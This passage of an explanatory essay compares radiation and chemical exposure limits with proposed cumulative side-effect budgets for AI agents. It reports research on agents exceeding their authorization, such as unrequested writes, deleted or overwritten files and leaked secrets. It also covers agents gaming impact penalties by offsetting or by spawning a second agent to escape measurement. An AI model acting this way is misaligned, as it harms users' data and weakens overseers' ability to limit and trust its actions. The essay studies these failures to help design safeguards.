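# Cumulative exposure limits in occupational and environmental health, and what they teach about budgets for AI side effects

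## Exposure limits and the idea of a side-effect budget

An exposure limit is a cap on how much contact a person may have with something harmful over a stated period. Regulators and professional bodies set such limits for radiation, metal fumes, solvents, noise and many other hazards. A single contact with one of these hazards usually does no detectable harm, but thousands of contacts can cause cancer, deafness or brain damage. Regulators who judged each contact separately would approve all of them, so many limits apply to total or average exposure instead.

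Some AI researchers and engineers want a similar rule for the side effects of AI systems, meaning changes a system causes that its task did not call for. Each action would use up part of a budget, and once the budget ran out, the system would have to stop or ask a person. Radiation protection and toxicology have worked with limits on accumulated harm for decades, so they are a good place to learn what such a budget would need to work.

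Exposure is contact between a person and a harmful agent, and it has an intensity and a duration. Dose is the amount of the agent that the person receives, in a defined unit. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), a reference work of the US Environmental Protection Agency, has separate definitions for the two, and they do come apart in practice: of two people in the same dusty room, the one doing heavy work breathes more air and takes in more dust. (Toxicologists use "agent" for a substance or a form of radiation. An AI agent is something else, a piece of software that carries out tasks by itself.)

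### A radiographer's year

About 24 million workers were exposed to natural or human-made radiation from 2010 to 2014, according to the UN Information Service (2022). They include hospital staff who work with X-rays, whose exposure limit is easy to follow from start to finish.

*A 10-year retrospective repeated cross-sectional study of occupational radiation exposure trends* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two hospitals in Chongqing, China, monitor their workers' radiation exposure. Each worker wears a badge on the chest or shoulder, outside the lead apron. The badge contains a crystal that stores energy from radiation and releases it as light when heated in a laboratory. The hospitals replace the badges every three months, and each worker's four readings add up to an annual dose. The dose is given in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by its estimated risk of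 causing cancer and heritable damage.

Suppose a radiographer's four badges read 0.10, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.11 mSv. The annual dose is 0.38 mSv, which was the average at one of the two hospitals in 2025. That is far below China's limit of 20 mSv a year, as are most colleagues' doses. Across 4,198 annual records, the hospitals' yearly averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.69 mSv. A few records exceeded the limit, the highest being 45.42 mSv for a radiotherapy worker in 2017. American radiographers seem to receive somewhat more than staff at these hospitals, with a median below 2 mSv a year according to *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology*, a joint guideline of a European and an American society of radiologists.

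The limit works because doses are added together. Four quarterly readings of 6 mSv are each far below the 20 mSv limit and would look fine if checked one at a time, but they total 24 mSv.

### The parts of a limit

The radiographer's limit has seven parts, and most exposure limits have some version of each. The first is the quantity counted, which here is only the dose from work, measured in millisieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many national regulators follow, applies its limits only to doses above the natural background, as ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* explains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also excludes radiation that workers receive as medical patients, according to its *Occupational Dose*.

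The dose-response curve describes how the probability or severity of harm changes with dose. For radiation, regulators assume that added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, which is why they can treat four doses of 6 mSv as equal to one of 24 mSv.

Whether a dose exceeds the limit can depend on the time window over which doses are added. ICRP recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. The American limit is 50 mSv in any year. The 45.42 mSv reading from 2017 is over the limit that Wu and colleagues used but under the American one. It would also be acceptable under ICRP's recommendation if the same worker received no more than 54.58 mSv over the other four years.

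A limit also needs to account for harmful agents that stay in the body. X-rays leave nothing behind when the machine goes off, but some other agents do. Welding fumes, for example, usually contain a little manganese, and the US health agency CDC notes that affected workers often have abnormal accumulations of it in the globus pallidus, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Manganese from last year's welding may therefore still be in a welder's body this year, and measuring today's air does not capture it.

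Dividing the total among sources determines how much of it each source may use. ICRP's occupational limit covers the sum of a worker's exposures, so a radiographer who works at two hospitals has a single allowance across both.

Choosing the number is also difficult. ICRP sets the limit at 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, and no physical measurement could settle that difference. For manganese, experts disagree. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends an average of at most 1 milligram per cubic metre of air, with up to 3 for short periods. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's legal limit is a ceiling of 5 that the air must never exceed. ACGIH, an association of industrial hygienists, recommends an average of 0.02 for the finest particles, which reach deep into the lungs. These figures do not all measure the same thing,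 but the spread is still large. CDC also cites studies in which welders exposed to less than 0.2 milligrams, a fifth of NIOSH's limit for average exposure, did worse on tests of brain function and motor skills.

The last part is monitoring. Workers have to wear badges, and someone has to read them and keep the records. Chinese law requires employers to keep a dose record for each radiation worker's whole life.

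### Side effects of AI systems

The standard example of a side effect in AI research is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world gives no value to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption elsewhere.

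Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general remedy. One idea was to penalize any "change to the environment". They reasoned that people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. As a variant, they suggested giving the agent "a limited 'budget' of impact", but they gave this idea only part of one sentence and did not specify a unit, a period or a size. They thought the main difficulty was defining what counts as a change.

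A penalty and a budget work differently, although the two ideas appear side by side. Let $R$ be the reward for the task and $I_t$ the impact of the action at step $t$. With a penalty, the agent maximizes

$$R - \lambda \sum_t I_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of impact. The agent then accepts any side effect that earns more than it costs, and the total can keep growing for as long as there is profitable work to do. With a budget, the agent maximizes $R$ subject to

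$$\sum_t I_t \le B,$$

and the total stays at or below $B$ however valuable the task is. Only the budget resembles an exposure limit.

AI agents now have access to email accounts, files and payment systems, and they do cause harmful side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. The tasks include structural traps, so these are not rates for ordinary office work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project that the agent was working on. These cases don't measure how often agents cause harm, but they show that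 the damage is real and sometimes permanent, as when a password is leaked and read.

Most side effects are milder than a wiped drive. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. They argue that developers usually test for catastrophic failures before release, while less severe effects like this one are more frequent and often go unnoticed. A cumulative limit seems most natural for this kind of harm, because each instance is too small to act on.

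All of these are unrequested changes that an AI system makes to things outside itself. A quite different kind of side effect consists of slow changes in people and institutions that use AI repeatedly. Someone who consults an assistant every day may come to rely less on their own judgment. An office that follows similar AI recommendations in thousands of cases may entrench a bias that no single case reveals. (The largest version of this worry, that humanity as a whole loses influence bit by bit, goes by the name of gradual disempowerment.)

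The difference matters for a budget. When an agent deletes a file, there is usually a log entry, a time and an identifiable cause. But when a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, there is no equivalent of an exposure badge to show whether the assistant contributed to the isolation, the person turned to it because they were already lonely, or both.

### What a check on each action can miss

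The simplest way for harm to get past individual checks is for the effects of permitted actions to add up. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to risk $250,000 in total over a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that total. But when a supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents see the same alert, and it makes sense for each of them to buy immediately. Every purchase passed its own check, yet the company went over its risk limit in all 300 runs of the simulation, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

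Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget of the kind that Amodei and colleagues had only hinted at. Before an action takes effect, a program that the agents cannot influence estimates the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other recovery. It adds a cautious version of that estimate to a shared running total and refuses the action if the total would exceed the limit. With this budget in place, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. That result depends on accurate estimates, which are easier to get in a simulation than in a real company. However accurate the estimates are, a check that considers each purchase separately cannot detect when the combined loss is too large. The warning that many low-impact AIs can together have a large impact rests on the same arithmetic.

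Harm can also build up in ways other than addition. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defines accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. In the paper's example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so a reviewer grading the replies one by one could pass them all. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider.

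Li and colleagues conclude from this that a developer who samples a system's outputs and finds nothing unacceptable has evidence about those outputs, but has not shown that years of use are safe. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Their conclusion seems right, and it holds even if the harms turn out to be small, because it concerns what a test can detect.

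Repeated use is not necessarily harmful. Li and colleagues use their comparison with social media to identify mechanisms to investigate "rather than assuming that repeated AI use is harmful". The conversation about trust is a scenario, not a finding. People also learn and come to feel supported through repetition, and much good advice is meant to change what someone believes. Even where there is harm, Li and colleagues do not treat it as a simple count of small failures. The same replies can have different consequences in a different order, and a later reply can undo the damage from an earlier one. If so, even a carefully kept running total could be the wrong tool for this kind of side effect.

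### The test for each part

The outward form of an exposure limit is easy to copy. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how irreversible its consequences are. The agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a limit the commander has set for the mission, a human must authorize the agent again. Like an exposure limit, this scheme has a quantity, a window, a number and a form of monitoring. But if the total is a plain sum, ten actions scored 0.1 count the same as one scored 1, and it is not obvious why ten changes that are slightly hard to reverse should be as bad as one that nobody can reverse.

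In radiation protection, adding up millisieverts requires three assumptions, which ICRPaedia sets out: that risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe threshold, that a small dose has the same effect whether it arrives at once or over a long time, and that radiation from inside the body is equivalent to radiation from outside. Without these assumptions, the sum of four badge readings would have no known relation to anyone's risk of cancer. People dispute them, but they are claims about how radiation harms the body, so evidence can count for or against them.

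Each part of an exposure limit works because of certain facts about the harm, so whether it would work for AI depends on whether those facts hold there too. The answer may well be different for deleted files than for a person's weakened judgment.

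## The quantity that is counted, and the baseline it is measured from

A running total makes sense only if every entry in it means the same thing. A radiographer's badge readings meet this condition almost automatically, since each comes from X-rays that reach the whole body. The condition is harder to meet for a technician who handles uranium. Inhaled dust irradiates the technician's lungs from inside, while gamma rays from nearby containers pass through the whole body. One annual limit covers both exposures, even though they differ in the type of radiation and the organs it reaches.

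### From joules to sieverts

ICRP turns such exposures into one number in three steps, which it describes in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. It starts from the absorbed dose $D$, the energy that radiation deposits in tissue ($\bar\varepsilon$) per unit of mass ($m$):

$$D = \frac{d\bar\varepsilon}{dm}.$$

One gray (Gy) is one joule per kilogram. This is a purely physical quantity, which a physicist could calculate without knowing anything about cancer.

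Equal amounts of energy do not do equal damage, however. Alpha particles, which uranium emits, harm cells more per joule than X-rays do. ICRP therefore multiplies each absorbed dose by a radiation weighting factor $w_R$. An annex to European law, *Radiation and tissue weighting factors*, sets this factor at 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. The sum over all types of radiation $R$ that reach an organ $T$ is the equivalent dose:

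$$H_T = \sum_R w_R D_{T,R}.$$

Organs differ too, so ICRP multiplies again by a tissue weighting factor $w_T$ and adds up the organs. The result is the effective dose, in sieverts:

$$E = \sum_T w_T H_T.$$

GreenFacts' *Tissue weighting factors according to ICRP 103* lists a weight of 0.12 each for the lung, breast, stomach, colon and bone marrow, 0.08 for the gonads, 0.04 for the thyroid and 0.01 for the skin. The weights for all tissues add up to 1, so a dose spread evenly over the body counts at its full value.

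Suppose the dust gives the technician's lungs 0.5 milligrays of alpha radiation and the gamma rays give every organ 2 milligrays. Then

$$E = 0.12 \times 20 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 \times 2 = 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 \text{ mSv}.$$

The dust deposits a quarter as much energy per kilogram as the gamma rays, and only in one organ, but it makes up more than a third of the 3.2 mSv total because the sievert measures estimated harm. ICRP puts that harm at about 5% per sievert, so the total corresponds to a risk of roughly 16 in 100,000, adjusted for severity.

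### The judgments inside the weights

Setting the weights takes a lot of ordinary epidemiology, but also some judgment about which harms matter most. ICRP bases the tissue weights on what it calls detriment, which combines the chances of fatal cancer, non-fatal cancer and severe heritable disease with the years of life lost. Researchers can use data on irradiated people to estimate how often thyroid cancer follows a given dose, but not to determine how many non-fatal thyroid cancers are as bad as one fatal lung cancer.

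The weights also average over people. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, point out that the risk from a given dose varies with age, sex and population, and call effective dose "an approximate indicator of possible risk". They accept the averages because one limit for all workers is practical and treats everyone alike. ICRP (2003) likewise calls the use of one set of radiation weights for every organ "a judgement of practicability".

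Because the weights involve judgment, two authorities can calculate different doses from the same exposure. Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations gives the gonads a weight of 0.25, about three times ICRP's. If a radioactive substance in the body delivers 10 mSv to the gonads and nothing elsewhere, the effective dose is 2.5 mSv under the American rules and 0.8 mSv under ICRP's. The American weight is older: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted effective dose in 1991, drawing on ICRP's 1977 recommendations, and ICRP has since lowered its estimate of heritable risk. The NRC now proposes to allow newer methods of calculation. ICRP advises against correcting individual records when weights change, so a worker's lifetime total may combine doses calculated with different formulas.

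Even with all these weights, the sievert does not cover every kind of radiation damage. Injuries such as cataracts occur only above a certain dose, and a sum that represents cancer risk predicts them poorly. The skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye therefore have separate limits, which Harrison and colleagues would prefer to see expressed in grays.

Chemicals have no general unit like the sievert. All radiation does harm by depositing energy in tissue, so the calculation of a dose in sieverts can start from a physical quantity. But manganese damages the brain and some solvents damage the liver, by different mechanisms, so adding milligrams of one to milligrams of the other does not give a useful measure of exposure. Toxicologists can compare substances that act in much the same way. For most others, regulators set a separate limit for each substance.

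### Counting unauthorized changes

AI agents that work with files and accounts at least leave something to count. In SABENCH, the benchmark behind *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a model receives an ordinary office request and can use email, a calendar and a system of support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes, or "writes", that the user has authorized. If $W(\tau)$ is the set of writes that the model makes during run $\tau$, its collateral damage is

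$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

or in words, the writes made minus the writes authorized. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the task's list, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows a little bookkeeping, such as marking a message as read after replying to it. A program compares the sets, so the verdict never depends on a language model's opinion.

In one SABENCH task, a client has complained by email about a technical fault, and the user asks the model to reply. The company also has an open ticket about the fault. Four of the 11 models send the reply and then add an unrequested comment to the ticket. Some users would welcome the comment, but SABENCH counts it as collateral damage.

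The 201 tasks contain four kinds of trap:

- The request may be ambiguous, as when a user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded and Alice has sent two.
- There may be a look-alike target, such as an older message on the same subject.
- The requested change may spread, for instance if moving a meeting sends invitations to outside partners.
- The request may tempt the model to do extra work, as with the ticket.

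Each model attempted each task once, and 337 of the 2,211 runs (15.2%) included an unauthorized write. Ambiguity was by far the most common trigger. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, although they had been instructed to ask, while the rate on all other tasks was 8.4%. Tasks that involved linked items, such as a recurring meeting or an email with a matching ticket, had about twice the rate of the rest.

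Gemini 3.1 Pro caused collateral damage in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. General competence does not explain the difference, because DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the user's goal about 88% of the time but caused collateral damage in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs. Caution explains some of it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3% of the tasks that were clear. In a smaller test with three models, an instruction to confirm risky writes first cut collateral damage by 52–71% but also lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points. The rates are probably out of date because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but the method is still useful.

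The boundary of what a user has authorized is partly a matter of policy. Counting only the writes that outsiders can see halves the overall rate, to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 of the writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and on the other 78 they agreed with the program 72 times. So most cases are clear, but a budget in this unit would need someone to rule on the rest.

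### The same two agents in opposite order

SABENCH counts breaches of authorization but does not measure their severity. A stray comment on an internal ticket and a reply to the wrong customer each count as one unauthorized write. Measuring harm requires adding severity weights, and the choice of weights can determine which agent looks safer.

GLM-5 caused collateral damage in 24 of its 201 runs. The damage was visible outside the company in 16 of these and stayed inside in the other 8. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 27 runs, 10 visible outside and 17 not. A company whose staff depend on an accurate calendar and ticket queue might reasonably count both kinds alike, in which case GLM-5 does better, with 24 points to 27. A law firm might consider external damage five times as bad as internal damage. GLM-5 then scores $8 + 5 \times 16 = 88$ and Claude Opus 4.6 scores $17 + 5 \times 10 = 67$,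 so Claude Opus 4.6 does better. The two models score equally when external damage counts 1.5 times as much as internal damage.

These counts are small enough that chance could account for either order. More testing would make the counts more precise but would not show whether the right weight is 1 or 5. ICRP has the same difficulty with thyroid and lung cancer, but it has decades of data on what happens to people after a dose. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the consequences of stray emails and altered tickets.

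Another choice is whether to count actions or results. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts results by inspecting the files after a coding agent has finished. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch. Four frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, and in 58.2% of all runs they both completed the task and caused the harm being tested for. This rate does not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm.

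An inspection at the end misses any change the agent has reversed. If an agent opens a private folder to everyone and closes it again an hour later, the final state shows no change, but a log of writes would show two unauthorized changes. Which record is better depends on whether anyone looked in the folder during that hour.

### Background radiation as a baseline

Measuring what an activity has added requires knowing what would have been there without it. Radiation limits exclude background radiation, a category that includes some artificial radiation and leaves out some natural radiation. The American rules treat fallout from nuclear weapons tests and from accidents such as Chernobyl as background because the employer has no control over it. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, notes that the EU directive exempts workers other than crew members from its rules on cosmic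 radiation, so the rules cover a pilot's exposure at altitude. ICRP treats radon in a workplace as occupational exposure only when it exceeds a level that national authorities choose.

These are policy decisions about who should be responsible for what. Once a regulator has made them, the baseline is fairly easy to estimate, because background radiation does not depend on whether the technician goes to work or what the technician does there. The baseline for an AI agent is harder to estimate because its surroundings can change in response to its actions.

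### Three baselines for an agent

Impact penalties need a baseline for the same reason. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer specified, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between the two states and $\lambda$ is the price of impact, as before.

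Naiff and Goel (2023) compare three choices of $b_t$ in *Low-impact agency*. Let $T_\varnothing$ be one step of the world in which the agent does nothing.

- With the starting state as baseline, $b_t = s_0$.
- With inaction from the start, $b_t = T_\varnothing^t(s_0)$, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- With stepwise inaction, $b_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

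An example shows how differently these behave. An agent works for 100 days in a shared folder of 1,000 files, while colleagues edit three files a day for their own work. The agent's task is to save five files that an automatic clean-up would delete on the first night, and it does. It also needlessly alters one file every day. No file is edited twice. The number of files that differ from the baseline is $d$.

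The table gives the agent's total charge after 100 days. The first two rows compare the folder with the baseline once, at the end. Stepwise inaction measures only one step at a time, so that row adds up 100 daily charges. The last row applies SABENCH's rule and counts the writes that the task did not authorize. Each of the three columns on the right shows the total if the agent then took one further course of action.

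| Baseline | Total charge | If the agent had done nothing | After undoing colleagues' edits | After deleting the five saved files | After repairing its own needless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 400 | 305 | 100 | 405 | 300 |
| Inaction from the start | 105 | 0 | 405 | 100 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 105 | 0 | 405 | 110 | 205 |
| Authorized writes | 100 | 0 | 400 | 105 | 200 |

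A sensible measure would count doing nothing as zero. It would rise when the agent undoes its colleagues' work or deletes files it has just saved, and fall when the agent repairs its own mistakes. None of the measures in the table meets all of these conditions.

With the starting state as baseline, natural change counts against the agent. Even if it never acts, its total is 305, nearly all of it from edits its colleagues made. It can also reduce its total from 400 to 100 by reversing everything they did. Naiff and Goel call this the interference problem and drop the baseline because of it.

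If the baseline is inaction from the start, the colleagues' edits don't count as impact, since they happen whether or not the agent acts. But the five saved files would not exist if the agent had never acted, so their continued existence does count, and the agent can reduce its measured impact by deleting them, which is called offsetting. In Lindner and colleagues' example, taken from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the designer rewarded the rescue but forgot to give any value to the vase being whole afterwards.

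Stepwise inaction, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, removes the incentive to offset. By the second day the saved files are part of the baseline, so deleting them adds to the penalty. But the agent's mistakes become part of the baseline just as quickly, so repairing a file is penalized as much as damaging it was. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that goes out shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch such delayed effects, a designer has to simulate what follows each action, and the robot is then penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it saves the vase but doesn't cancel any of that penalty.

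Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing from the start of the plan. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to reverse changes from long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. Harmful offsetting could still occur within the plan.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true for an agent that edits files. But an agent driving a car round a bend would crash if it did nothing, and a crash is a poor baseline for judging its steering.

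### How a slow drift gets through

In the folder, the agent's stepwise charge is six files on the first day and one file on every day after that. An alarm set at ten files a day would never go off, even though by the end the agent has needlessly altered a tenth of the folder. Each day's charge is measured from the folder as the agent left it the day before, so it leaves out earlier damage. A cap of 50 on the running sum would stop the agent on day 46. A daily threshold low enough to catch one altered file would be a poor substitute, because it would also have blocked the rescue of the five.

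Daily results can be added up only if each one covers just that day's changes. Measuring from the starting state, or from inaction since the start, covers everything since day one, so summing the results over 100 days would count a needless edit from the first day 100 times. A stepwise baseline counts each change once, as does a tally of unauthorized writes. A radiation worker's record is similar, because each badge reading covers only the dose that work added in that period. The record doesn't need to subtract repairs, since a dose can't be undone. People can often undo changes to files, and a running sum that ignores those repairs would overstate the remaining damage.

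### Measuring what an agent can still do

A count of altered files treats a change that takes a minute to undo like one that is permanent. Krakovna and colleagues tried to capture the difference with a measure called relative reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ if it follows the plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with distance and is 0 if there is no way to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $S$, compared with the baseline:

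$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a room has four possible states, because a robot can be on the left or the right and a vase can be whole or broken. Crossing the room takes one step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the baseline state the robot is on the right and the vase is whole, so the two states with a whole vase have reachabilities of 1 and 0.9. If the robot breaks the vase, both fall to 0, and the penalty is $(1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475$. If the robot instead tips the vase over and can stand it up again in one step, the reachabilities fall to 0.9 and 0.81, and the penalty is $(0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475$, a tenth as much. The severity weight comes from the structure of the room, so no committee has to choose it.

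Attainable utility preservation, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of $N$ auxiliary goals. For each goal $i$, $q_i(a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action compares these values with the values after doing nothing:

$$\frac{|q_1(a) - q_1(\varnothing)| + \dots + |q_N(a) - q_N(\varnothing)|}{|q_1(\varnothing)| + \dots + |q_N(\varnothing)|}.$$

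If two goals are each worth 10 under inaction, an action that raises one to 14 and lowers the other to 8 has a penalty of $(4+2)/20 = 0.3$. Attainable utility preservation deliberately counts gains as well as losses. An agent that copies an administrator's password makes nothing harder to reach, so its relative reachability penalty is zero, but attainable utility preservation penalizes it for becoming able to do much more. Naiff and Goel note that an agent can avoid this penalty by creating a second agent, whose growing abilities do not appear in the first one's score.

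Neither formula avoids value judgments. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. In the other measure, the judgment is the choice of goals. Naiff and Goel illustrate the danger with an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, which will shift the planets' orbits significantly within a billion years. If impact means mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues conclude that measures of this type still need some notion of what is valuable.

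### What could serve as a unit

The unauthorized write is probably the most workable unit at present for counting unrequested changes to files, accounts and other systems. Software can count these writes from a log, and the count excludes both other people's actions and the benefits of the agent's task. A single total for all writes would still be a mistake, because deleting a file and emailing a stranger are too different to add together. Separate budgets for deletions, external messages and permission changes would be closer to how regulators handle different chemicals, such as manganese and a solvent. Entries within each budget would be more alike, though not identical, and an operator could give credit for a repair that the agent makes before anyone has relied on the damaged version.

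Where losses have a price, money can serve as a common unit for several kinds of change, as it did for the simulated purchasing agents. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would be more principled, but they require a model of everything the agent could do next. Such a model is feasible in a small simulated world, but Naiff and Goel present the formal versions as first steps that are not ready for real problems.

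None of these units fits slow changes in people. An assistant that gradually weakens someone's judgment makes no unauthorized write, and the change has no market price. There is also no baseline, because nobody can observe how the same person would have developed without the assistant. A comparison group can provide an average for a population, but not a figure for one user. Hours of use and message counts are easy to record, but they measure exposure rather than dose. Converting them to a dose would require something like ICRP's weights, which are based on knowledge of how often harm follows exposure.

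## Thresholds and the linear no-threshold model in radiation and toxicology

Some injuries occur only when the dose passes a threshold, while for others any increase in dose may raise the chance of harm. Setting limits on small exposures requires knowing which pattern applies, because exposures that stay below a threshold and leave no residue or damage can continue indefinitely without hurting anyone.

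### Burns and cancers

A high dose of radiation burns the skin because it kills more cells than the tissue can replace. The burn gets worse as the dose rises, but at a low enough dose the surviving cells fill the gaps and no burn appears. Radiation specialists call such injuries tissue reactions. Limits for them are fairly easy to justify because, as NRC explains, a regulator can find the threshold by experiment or observation and set the limit some way below it.

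Cancer can start with damage to the DNA of a single cell. More radiation makes that damage more likely, but it doesn't make the resulting cancer more severe. Specialists call cancer and heritable disease stochastic effects, meaning that they occur by chance.

A harm may be misclassified. Cataracts have long counted as tissue reactions, and ICRP now puts their threshold at about 500 milligrays (mGy), but some research suggests that they may be stochastic. An American advisory council has recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 150 to 50 mSv. NRC is keeping the 150 mSv limit for now, partly because it is less than half the new threshold. This argument seems weak if damage to the lens accumulates, since a worker who received the full 150 mSv every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year.

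### The linear model and its correction

For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT). Let $\lambda_0$ be the rate at which people of a given age and sex die of cancer without the extra radiation. After a dose $D$ the rate becomes

$$\lambda(D) = \lambda_0 (1 + \beta D),$$

where $\beta$ is the excess relative rate per gray. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a dose of 100 mGy raises the rate by 5%. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood), so 100 mGy would raise that share to roughly 21%. The model applies the same slope all the way down, so 1 mGy raises the rate by 0.05%.

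Most of the evidence comes from high doses that people received all at once, and the slope may be gentler when the dose is small or arrives slowly. One reason to expect this is that cells repair some DNA damage, and repair may work better when the damage is sparse. In that case the curve bends upward, with an excess of $\beta_1 D + \beta_2 D^2$. A straight line drawn from zero to a point at a high dose $D_h$ has slope $\beta_1 + \beta_2 D_h$, which is too steep near zero. Radiation scientists correct for this with the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF):

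$$\beta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{high}}}{\text{DDREF}}, \qquad \text{DDREF} = 1 + \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} D_h.$$

ICRP uses a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF) of 2 for solid cancers, which halves the risk per unit dose estimated from high doses when it is applied to low doses. Its estimate of about 5% harm per sievert already includes this reduction. NRC notes that the right DDREF is uncertain and partly a matter of scientific judgment.

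Adding up badge readings to track risk depends on risk being proportional to dose. If risk instead rose with the square of the dose and each exposure acted separately, four doses of 6 mSv would carry a quarter of the risk of a single dose of 24 mSv ($4 \times 6^2 = 144$, against $24^2 = 576$). With a threshold of 10 mSv per exposure, the four doses would carry no risk.

### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

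The most influential evidence is the Life Span Study of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the study covers 86,611 people who were in one of the cities in August 1945 and still alive in October 1950. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they were during the bombing and what shielded them, then tracked deaths for decades. ICRP concludes that solid cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates makes any effect increasingly hard to detect.

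Atomic bomb survivors are an imperfect guide to a radiographer's risk because they received their doses within moments rather than over decades. They are also unrepresentative, because the weakest died before 1950 and many healthy adults were away at war when the bombs fell.

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids these problems by using badge records. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States for an average of 35 years. By the end, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The study compared workers who had different total doses but the same country, age, sex, birth period, social class and length of employment. At each point in time, it counted only doses received at least ten years earlier, because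 a cancer takes years to develop and kill.

The excess relative rate for solid cancer was 0.52 per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. The average worker's total was only 17.7 mGy, which at that slope means a 0.9% higher rate of fatal solid cancer. A straight line fitted the data reasonably well, but the slope became steeper when the researchers left out higher doses:

| Cumulative doses included | Excess relative rate per Gy | 90% interval |
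|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Up to 400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
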